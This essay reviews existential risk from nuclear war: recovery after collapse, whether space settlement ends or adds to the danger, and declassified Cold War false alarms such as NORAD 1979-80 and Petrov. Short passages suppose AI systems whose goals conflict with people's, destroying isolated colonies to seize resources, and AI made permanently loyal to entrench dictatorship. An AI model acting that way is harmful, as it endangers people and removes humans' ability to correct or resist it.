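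In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures over a thousand years to explore how resources affect repeated collapses. In each, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades and restarts with part of the original stock. One future, an authoritarian world short of resources, starts with 400 units and uses 1.2 a year, so its first collapse comes within about 333 years. It restarts 40 years later with 15% of the stock, enough for only another 50 years.

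Across the ten futures, civilisations were active 38% to 100% of the time, and the results depended most on how fast they used resources and how much they recovered after a collapse. Blanco and colleagues chose these inputs to suit each story rather than measuring them. The model also restarts every collapsed civilisation automatically. The simulation is therefore useful for thinking about how long a rebuilt civilisation might last, but it doesn't show whether survivors would rebuild.

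### What past disasters can and cannot tell us

Optimists often cite the Black Death, which killed a quarter to a half of Europe's people and perhaps a tenth of the world's in the fourteenth century. Europe's population recovered in about two centuries, and technology kept advancing. Some economic historians think the plague sped up growth by leaving more land for each worker and raising wages. Unlike a nuclear war, however, the plague did not burn towns or fields.

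The atomic bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima and killed around 140,000 people in 1945, yet trains were running again on a limited service within days and the population had passed its pre-war level by about 1955. MacAskill notes that some of the services that returned quickly had been outside the blast area, that one reopened bank had lost most of its records and paid customers on trust, and that large parts of the city were still in ruins years later. The rest of Japan could also send food and builders, but nobody could do that for the whole world.

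Rome is a more worrying case, because its population peaked at about a million and did not pass that number again until the 1930s. But the loss was local, and some historians, including Walter Scheidel, argue that Europe later industrialised partly because no empire ever replaced Rome. The Bronze Age collapse around 1200 BC ended Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire, but other societies carried on and new ones arose.

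Jehn also describes a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to trace population changes over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Populations that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster. Jehn concludes that modern civilisation, which has little experience of collapse, might recover more slowly.

In all these cases most of the world was unaffected. No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so history provides much stronger evidence that humanity can recover from a regional catastrophe than from a war that kills 99% of people.

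### How long recovery might take

Jehn estimated that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allowed about 2,000 years for people to establish farming, 2,500 for farming societies to develop into complex states, and 500 for those states to industrialise. Survivors who kept farming could skip the first 2,000 years. These are typical times under good conditions, and Jehn is unsure that the final step would happen at all, since industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

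Industrialisation began independently only once, so it is hard to tell how likely it would be to happen again. Rome and Song China may both have come close, which suggests that Britain was not unique, and industry spread so fast that no second society had time to invent it independently. But people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were not close to industrial technology. MacAskill's answer is that, unlike these societies, people after a collapse would know that industry was possible and roughly how it worked.

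Rodriguez's draft starts from a guess that a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise. She multiplies several guesses about how much faster industrialisation would be the second time and gets a speed-up of 3 to 90 times, or a recovery in 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise, she would expect recovery to take 1,000 to 33,000 years.

The result depends heavily on one of those guesses, that surviving institutions and values would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, her other guesses put recovery anywhere from nine times faster to nearly twice as slow, or about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Even 18,000 years is a tiny part of 500 million, so the argument for delay still holds.

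Rodriguez's estimate of the odds is less secure. She puts the chance of recovering technological civilisation between 97% and 99.99%, but she gets this figure by asking whether natural hazards would kill everyone first. This method assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise. If they settled into stable farming and population growth absorbed every gain in food, they could survive for a million years without building a rocket. She later became somewhat more worried about such stagnation, mainly because climate change could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

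The evidence suggests that recovery is more likely than permanent failure, mostly because survivors would have a long time and many separate places in which to try to rebuild. It does not show whether the chance of recovery is nearer 80% or 99%. Gloor's range is reasonable, but nobody has the data to justify a figure such as 99.99%.

### Damage that rebuilding would not repair

All these estimates count recovery as regaining technology. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines it as regaining enough technology for a civilisation to cause its own collapse again, and finds little or no research on what would happen after that. The recovered world would face the same dangers as ours, perhaps with fewer easily accessible resources, and could collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* tries to quantify a series of such collapses and recoveries.

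A recovered civilisation might also have worse politics. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent or lead to extinction, though nobody can rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's progress than today's.

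Shulman agrees that people should not treat nuclear war mainly as a direct extinction risk, and argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could make other catastrophes more likely. It could disrupt international cooperation and end features of liberal democracy that may have arisen partly by luck. These effects don't require a severe nuclear winter, so disputes about smoke and famine have little bearing on his argument.

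One of his examples is biological weapons. A state with a secret arsenal of them might release everything during an all-out war, just as the war was destroying other countries' means of defence. This matters for Rodriguez's calculation about separate groups of survivors, because a disease that spread between them could kill groups that had nothing else in common, and their fates would no longer be independent.

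Shulman's other example is a war that largely destroys Russia and the NATO countries, including the supply chains that make their computer chips, and leaves China dominant just as developers are close to building AI as capable as people. He thinks this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarian rule, in which one dictator's values override everyone else's.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how AI could make such rule last. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might turn against them. Automated armies and bureaucracies would let a ruler manage with far fewer supporters, and AI systems would be much easier to make permanently loyal than people. AI could also search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A world government with no rival states might then keep the same constitution for an extremely long time.

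Vasco Grilo, who has argued that nuclear war is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, accepted that these considerations were relevant but questioned how likely they were. He pointed out that Shulman, Finnveden and Riedel, in their paper on the subject, mostly argue that AI could lock in a regime's values and say much less about how likely this is. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century were below one in a hundred million.

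Grilo also thought researchers had barely studied how much it would matter whether a democracy or an autocracy developed powerful AI first. He guessed that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism does not involve a major catastrophe, so he thought people worried about that risk should work on it directly. When Shulman said that a war would greatly raise the chance of a hidden biological arsenal being released, Grilo asked for evidence.

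Shulman agreed that academic journals had published little about AI developed under dictatorships, but he did not think lock-in was a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led AI development. Grilo's figure of one in a hundred million is no better supported than Shulman's concern. It requires being very confident that nuclear war is unlikely, that it would rarely change who controls AI, or that control of AI would rarely become permanent. The lack of research that Grilo describes is a reason to doubt such confidence.

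In one of Shulman's examples, biological weapons kill the remaining survivors, so humanity never expands. In the other, a dictatorship with advanced AI might expand very successfully and take its values with it, so a war could ruin much of what people hope for from the future without making humanity any less likely to become spacefaring. Gloor argues that, for people whose main concern is preventing suffering, some futures that include space colonisation would be worse than extinction.

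## Whether space settlement would end the nuclear danger or add to it

A rebuilt civilisation could fight another nuclear war, so recovery would only give humanity more time unless the danger eventually fell. The time of perils hypothesis, named after Sagan's phrase, holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Many supporters of space settlement expect it to cause this drop. Some critics think settlement would come too late and protect people from the wrong dangers, and others think it would create new ways to fight a nuclear war.

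### Settlements as lifeboats

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, proposed looking for the heat that very large alien civilisations would give off. Such civilisations can exist only if some species outlive their own weapons. The astronomers granted that a fixed yearly chance of extinction makes extinction inevitable eventually, and that the chance may well rise as technology improves. But they argued that this applies only while a species can destroy itself and all its colonies.

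One self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would protect humanity from a war fought on a single planet, and the colonists could later repopulate the Earth. Settlements around a nearby star would also protect humanity from a war between planets. Humanity could then keep expanding even if settlements sometimes died out, as long as they usually founded new ones first.

A constant danger to each settlement need not doom the species. Suppose each settlement founds another every 1,000 years and lasts 10,000 years, on average. If humanity starts with one settlement, the chance that they all eventually die out is 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 10%. If it starts with three, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This assumes that there is always somewhere new to settle and that the settlements' fates are independent. Much of the disagreement is about the second assumption.

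Nuclear war fits the lifeboat argument better than most dangers do, because the blast, fallout and smoke of a war on Earth could not reach Mars. A self-sustaining settlement there would very probably prevent such a war from ending the species, though it would not make the war less likely or help the billions of people in its path. The settlement would also make recovery less doubtful, because the settlers would still have industrial technology.

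### What the end of the peril would be worth

The philosopher David Thorstad tests the time of perils hypothesis with a series of models in *High risk, low reward*. The first assumes that the risk of extinction per century, r, stays constant. If each century of human life has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth.

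Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and someone could cut this century's risk to 18% without changing the risk in later ones. Humanity would gain an extra 2% chance of surviving this century and, on average, four more, which is an expected gain of a tenth of a century. So people who think the danger is both great and permanent have less reason to work on reducing this century's risk than they might suppose, because humanity would probably not last long afterwards.

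The result changes if the danger ends. Thorstad supposes that N perilous centuries at risk r come first, followed by a much lower risk for ever. The chance of reaching safety is

(1 − r)^N

which is the formula for yearly risk with centuries in place of years. Let V be the value of a safe future. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, V is 999 centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

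f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

The first part is the gain during the perilous period, which is never worth more than f centuries. The second part is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large.

With two perilous centuries at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. An extra 1.6% chance of 999 centuries is worth about 16 centuries. (One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160, but his table and formula both give 16.) The gain shrinks quickly if the peril lasts longer or the later risk is higher:

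| Perilous centuries | Chance of surviving them | Centuries gained if later risk is 0.1% per century | Centuries gained if later risk is 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have left.

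Thorstad's 20% covers every existential risk, and nuclear war may be a small part of it. If nuclear war were the only risk, Ord's estimate of one in a thousand per century would give humanity a 95% chance of lasting 50 centuries. The model is bleak only for people who think the total risk is high, or who think nuclear war is much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than Ord does.

### Ways the peril might end

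Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and considers greater unity among nations as one way it might happen. Some countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as those countries' governments are. It might therefore take existential risk up to twenty times as seriously, but cutting that risk from 20% to 0.1% requires a two-hundredfold reduction.

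Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In his economic model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of risk, whereas the most feared dangers come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay for it. Nuclear weapons support this objection, since some of the world's richest countries have kept them for decades.

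Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that advanced AI might end the peril by managing all the other risks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, listed 18 premises that this version of the hypothesis may need, including that people can build such a system safely and that it would keep risk low indefinitely. It judged it reasonable to give this version a low probability, because so many uncertain premises would all have to be true.

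Thorstad objects that space settlement would mainly remove dangers that are already small. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six overall, but only one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. If settlement removed all three risks, the total would fall only from about 16.7% to about 16.5%. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and from AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Thorstad thinks an AI able to control the whole Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. He accepts that distance might protect a civilisation spread over many stars, but thinks such a civilisation is many millennia away.

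Ord's more general reason for doubt is that disease, war, tyranny and bad values that become permanent are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. Hostile AI would probably affect every planet. The size of this correlation matters more than the number of settlements. Suppose each planet has a 1% chance of destruction per century, and one disaster in ten destroys every planet at once. The risk to the species then cannot fall below 0.1% per century, even with a thousand planets.

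In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that not every settlement would be exposed. A hostile AI or a computer virus that travels as a signal needs someone to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse contact with other planets. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a very long future.

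A commenter answered that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, since it could send an automated weapon more easily than people could send a colony. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to destroy hermits at the edge of the solar system, and that the hermits could watch for an approaching weapon. The commenter pointed out that an AI's reasons for killing isolated people on Earth, such as wanting all available resources, would apply equally to a colony on Pluto.

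This exchange is hard to resolve, but it concerns AI far more than nuclear weapons. A nuclear war between states on Earth would spread to a settlement only if the settlers were allies, subjects or enemies of one side. Thorstad's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that settlement would end the time of perils, but much less reason to doubt that it would protect humanity from nuclear war.

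### Taking the weapons along

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space has already made nuclear war more likely. He counts long-range missiles as space weapons because they travel through space to reach their targets. *Not so dark skies*, a detailed reply in The Space Review, objects that only weapons based in space are space weapons, and that blaming settlement for missiles is like blaming the car industry for tanks. Under either definition, rockets made it possible to destroy a distant country in half an hour, but giving up settlement now would not remove any missiles.

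According to The Space Review's summary, Deudney predicts that settled worlds would be likely to fight wars, and that someone might use an asteroid as a weapon. Military pressure from settlements near the Earth could weaken the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, or push the Earth towards a totalitarian world government. Some settlers might evolve or engineer themselves into new species with little sympathy for the rest of humanity. In his review of Deudney's book, Bleddyn Bowen writes that nuclear weapons would remain a reliable way of waging war, and that a settled solar system would still live under mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first.

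Émile Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that the wars might be hard to prevent. Settlers on different worlds would develop different bodies, minds, languages and beliefs, and would struggle to trust one another. When one group armed itself for defence, its neighbours could not be sure it was not preparing to attack, so they would arm too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

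Within a country, people escape the dilemma by accepting a government that can punish violence. Torres thinks no government could do this between stars. News of a war 20 light years away would take 20 years to reach rulers on Earth, and ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to get there. Deterrence might fail too. If there were many armed civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and an attacker with a good enough weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. Torres concludes that spreading into space could make human extinction more likely.

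Asteroids are the most vivid example of a new weapon. In 1964, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox suggested that a captured asteroid two to eight kilometres wide would make an ideal deterrent. It would strike with the energy of several million megatons of explosive, and the victims might mistake it for a natural disaster. In *Planet wars*, published by Open Forum, Deudney argues that essentially the same technology can steer an asteroid away from the Earth or towards it, so only a consortium of leading states should be allowed to develop it.

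Sagan had popularised the same concern in the 1990s, according to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, although asteroids were also one of his main reasons for settling space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), gives the traditional estimate of the risk of an extinction-causing asteroid impact as about one in 100 million per year. If the ability to steer asteroids created even a one-in-a-million yearly chance that someone would deliberately cause such an impact, that risk would be a hundred times the natural one.

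But steering an asteroid into the Earth is much harder than steering one away. The Space Review points out that an asteroid on course to hit the Earth will miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late, whereas hitting the Earth on purpose requires great accuracy over years or decades. A suitable asteroid might not pass near a given target for centuries. Any programme to protect the Earth from asteroids would track the large ones and would probably notice a change of course in time to reverse it, unless an insider hid the data.

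NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of the asteroid Dimorphos by hitting it in 2022, but Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. An asteroid two kilometres wide would have roughly 2,000 times the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by one two-thousandth as much. For destroying a country, nuclear weapons are smaller, quicker, and easier to hide and aim than asteroids. Asteroids could add to the danger in a distant future with a large space mining industry, but they would hardly change the balance of power now.

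### What distance does to a war

Rendall thinks distance would make war between planets difficult and usually pointless. States fight when they have something to fight about and can reach each other. Bolivia and Bhutan have little contact and don't go to war with each other, and one theory holds that South America has had relatively few wars between states partly because of barriers such as the Amazon. Deudney expects weapons to overcome the distances, so that the solar system would be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that a bomb matters much less if it takes a long time to arrive and the target can prepare.

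Travel times support Rendall's view in the case of ordinary missiles. A warhead takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but a spacecraft typically takes more than half a year to reach Mars. A government on Mars would have months to check a warning, while a president on Earth might have minutes. Settlers would still live in sealed habitats that one warhead could destroy, so the extra time would help them only if they could intercept the attack or move. A base on the Moon, about three days away, would have much less protection.

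Beam weapons are a harder case, because light takes only 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Deudney suggests that giant lasers might strike targets across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, though he accepts that distances in the outer solar system are too great for this. A commenter on Rendall's post cites an estimate that lasers are effective only to about one light-second, or 300,000 kilometres, against a target that can react. Even at its closest, Mars is about 180 times that distance from Earth.

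A town on Mars cannot move out of the way, however, so the weapon is limited by how far its beam spreads. Infrared light from a mirror ten metres wide would spread to about 13 kilometres by the time it reached Mars at its closest. A one-gigawatt laser, with the output of a large power station, would then light the ground with only a few per cent of the strength of sunlight. With a mirror a kilometre wide, the spot would shrink to about 130 metres and the light would be over a hundred times as strong as sunlight. Physics therefore does not rule out Deudney's weapon, but it would need an enormous structure. The other side could see that structure and could perhaps attack it, or use mirrors of its own as a shield.

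Defenders would have a greater advantage in a war between stars. Ćirković calls interstellar warfare an oxymoron. An attacking fleet would have no supplies nearby, while the defenders could use everything in their own system and destroy anything worth stealing. Attackers could get the same resources without a fight from billions of undefended stars. The remaining motive is belief, but he thinks such wars would be rare because people can spread ideas far more easily by radio.

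Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating Mars and distant galaxies as if they posed the same problem. He argues that communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial for a government, and that even delays of years or decades resemble those that ancient empires managed. He says there is no support for the idea that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict. The point about delays weakens Torres's case within the solar system, but it also weakens the claim that settlers there would be safe, because a colony close enough to govern is also close enough to attack. Once humanity is too spread out for one government, its settlements may also be too far apart to fight.

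The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed the extreme case, a war between two civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy, and Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, has summarised the analysis. Missiles moving at 90% of the speed of light would give a defender in the nearest large galaxy up to 250,000 years of warning. Invasion ships would have to brake, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge comparing the braking to a gigantic beacon. Lasers would give no warning but could hit only targets whose future position the attacker could predict.

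*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, reports a huge error in how Millidge treats the spread of a laser beam. If the critique is correct, the attacker's position would be even worse. Wiblin is less reassuring about the next few centuries, because people on Earth and Mars would be easy targets on planets whose orbits can be predicted far in advance. Real safety would come from many habitats on varied orbits, which he thinks people could have within 1,000 years.

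Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives a newer argument that settlement makes matters worse. It concerns disasters that could spread through a whole galaxy, such as self-replicating machines, and does not depend on war. The more independent civilisations there are, the more likely it is that one eventually causes such a disaster. If a thousand settlements each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one per century, the total chance would be about 1% per century. One reply is that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would outrun any disaster, so some would always survive. Stone's argument is strong if such disasters are possible, but nuclear weapons cannot cause them. A nuclear bomb destroys what is near it, so spreading out helps against it.

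### When a settlement would begin to protect anyone

A settlement protects humanity from nuclear war only once it can survive without Earth. Another commenter on Rendall's post points out that living on any other planet would probably require technology at least as advanced as today's, and that settlements might depend on Earth's manufacturing for a long time.

One reader argued that a settlement that was only partly independent would still make humanity safer if it could outlast a nuclear winter and then send people home, even if it could not last forever. This is true, but such a colony would matter only if nobody on Earth survived, since survivors in places such as New Zealand could rebuild without a return flight. The colony would also need working ships, enough people to start again, and stores for several years. A well-stocked refuge on Earth could do much of this at a far lower cost,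 although unlike a colony it would be exposed to a disaster that affected the whole planet.

According to The Space Review, Deudney wants humanity to give up space settlement, or at least delay it for several centuries. How much a delay would reduce humanity's chance of reaching safety depends on which dangers settlement could end. If it could end dangers with a combined risk of 20% per century, waiting three more centuries would roughly halve that chance. If it could end only the risk of nuclear extinction, which Ord puts at one in a thousand per century, the same delay would reduce the chance by about 0.3%. Thorstad's doubts about settlement as a refuge are therefore also a reason not to rush into it.

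Rival states could put weapons near the Moon or learn to move asteroids long before any town on Mars could survive without supplies from Earth. During that period, which might last for decades or centuries, expansion into space could give states more to fight over and more ways to fight, while a nuclear war on Earth could still kill everyone who had left by cutting off their supplies.

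## False alarms and weapons accidents

A nuclear war could start inadvertently, either because someone mistakenly believes an attack is under way or because people lose control of events or weapons. No such war has happened, so researchers study near misses, incidents that could plausibly have led to a nuclear detonation, in war or by accident, but did not. Governments have declassified records of several near misses. The incidents usually appear less alarming in these records than in popular retellings, though a few details are more worrying.

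### From a warning to a launch

Missile silos don't move, and an enemy knows where they are, so accurate warheads could destroy most of them. A government that wants to use its land-based missiles after such an attack begins may have to fire them before the warheads land. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, without waiting for an explosion, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so their commanders can wait to see whether the attack was real.

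Satellites would give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Officers have to check the signal, brief the president and pass on any order within that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Jimmy Carter, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time.

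People disagree about how far the United States depends on launching early, since a president can keep that option and still refuse to use it. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, argued that writing early launch into the war plans in the late 1970s weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really happening. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the United States and Russia still keep warheads ready to fire within minutes. But Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, defends land-based missiles and thinks talk of a "hair trigger" is exaggerated.

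A warning signal goes through several checks before a decision. The American senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines while radars on the ground detect the missile itself, so whatever causes a false reading in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado that watches for attacks, then shared its analysis with the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

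When something looks odd, duty officers at the four posts hold a missile display conference by telephone. If a threat seems possible, they bring in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference. Only a missile attack conference includes the president. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

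One of those four alarms came on 3 October 1979, when a west coast radar detected what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning the Pentagon connected William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski, Odom (1979) wrote that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. (The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.) No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not alert anyone more senior. The radar had detected a spent rocket falling out of orbit. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

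### Test data that looked like an attack

Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and silos. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern also appeared at more than one command post, so it did not look like a local fault.

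Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), wrote that nobody had been able to reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

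Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally but detected no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in a secret report, forwarded by William Odom in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers had judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

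Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same account. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that the telegram was wrong about why the fighters took off. Brown's account is still the better evidence, because he was reporting secretly to his own president, who had every reason to want the truth.

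The alarm therefore stopped two steps short of a launch, because officers would still have had to convene a missile attack conference and the president would have had to give the order. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that no responsible official had heard about the alarm at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Americans could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying and was disturbed by American complacency.

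Brown also told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Within four months, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. On 5 March 1980 a radar computer processed a simulated target as real, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains why neither incident escalated. A general was supervising each test, and NORAD had given everyone concerned 72 hours' notice of the second.

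### A faulty chip and the number 2

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began to turn some of those zeros into 2s at random. On 28 May, displays at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for a few seconds, and displays at the backup command centre showed 9,000. Officers dismissed the readings as one of the random failures that NORAD saw two or three times a year.

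The physicist Pavel Podvig has reconstructed the next alarm minute by minute on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC told bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported all was clear, and the crews shut the engines down. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and after that a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles. A later display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, although nothing had exploded.

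Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater report that they did so because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the alarm began, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. The alarm ended after 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some bomber crews started their engines again.

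Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and that people had correctly overruled a machine. They explained the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this "way too generous". He sees no good reason for calling that conference, or for sounding the alert on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. He thinks officers gave too much weight to one display and followed their checklists even after they had stopped believing it. In his view, keeping a human in the loop guarantees little if the procedures assume that an attack could come at any minute.

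A famous story about Brzezinski may belong to this alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other sensors had detected nothing. The story is usually dated to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the number of missiles better. However, the story is hard to reconcile with the June records, because NORAD had assessed the data as false about nine minutes before the threat assessment conference began.

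The faults were easy to fix once the alarm had exposed them. NORAD had never been able to see what it was sending to the other posts, so engineers added a display and changed the format of the test message. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, and now told him to check NORAD's figures against the sensors first. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, judged in 1981 that these changes should prevent the same false alarms. It could not rule out a different fault, and Brown warned Carter to expect one.

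Scott Sagan worried about what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test, which was a realistic possibility. In March 1980, eleven weeks before the June alarm, the Soviet navy fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one of them followed a path unusual enough to trigger a threat assessment conference. If that launch had come on 3 June, the sensor data would have appeared to confirm at least part of the false warning from the faulty chip.

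### Whether Petrov prevented a war

WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) recounts Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's memories of working at the command centre for the early-warning satellites, mostly long shifts watching a screen on which nothing happened. On 26 September 1983, he was starting a midnight shift when the sirens went off and the computer reported five American missiles. Petrov had learned that a real attack would involve hundreds, and the radars had found nothing. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he did not know for sure. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

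Podvig argued in an earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the popular claim that a Soviet launch would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack misunderstands Soviet plans. Soviet forces expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, and were not ready to launch on warning. In the 1980s they were moving towards launching during an attack, after the first warheads had exploded. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, whatever Petrov did, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. The General Staff and the political leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command that made the missiles ready to fire.

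The Soviet Perimeter system supports this reading. It was designed to let a few officers in a bunker order a retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leaders had been lost. A state confident that it would fire before any warhead landed would have needed such a system less.

Podvig is convincing about how the system worked. It is less certain what frightened leaders would have done, and he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command would itself have been dangerous, because the Americans might have noticed Soviet forces getting ready and responded. After the 1980 alarms, journalists had asked the Pentagon about a similar chain reaction starting on the American side, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Petrov made the right decision with poor information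 and probably prevented an early step towards nuclear war, though several more steps would have had to follow.

### The Norwegian rocket

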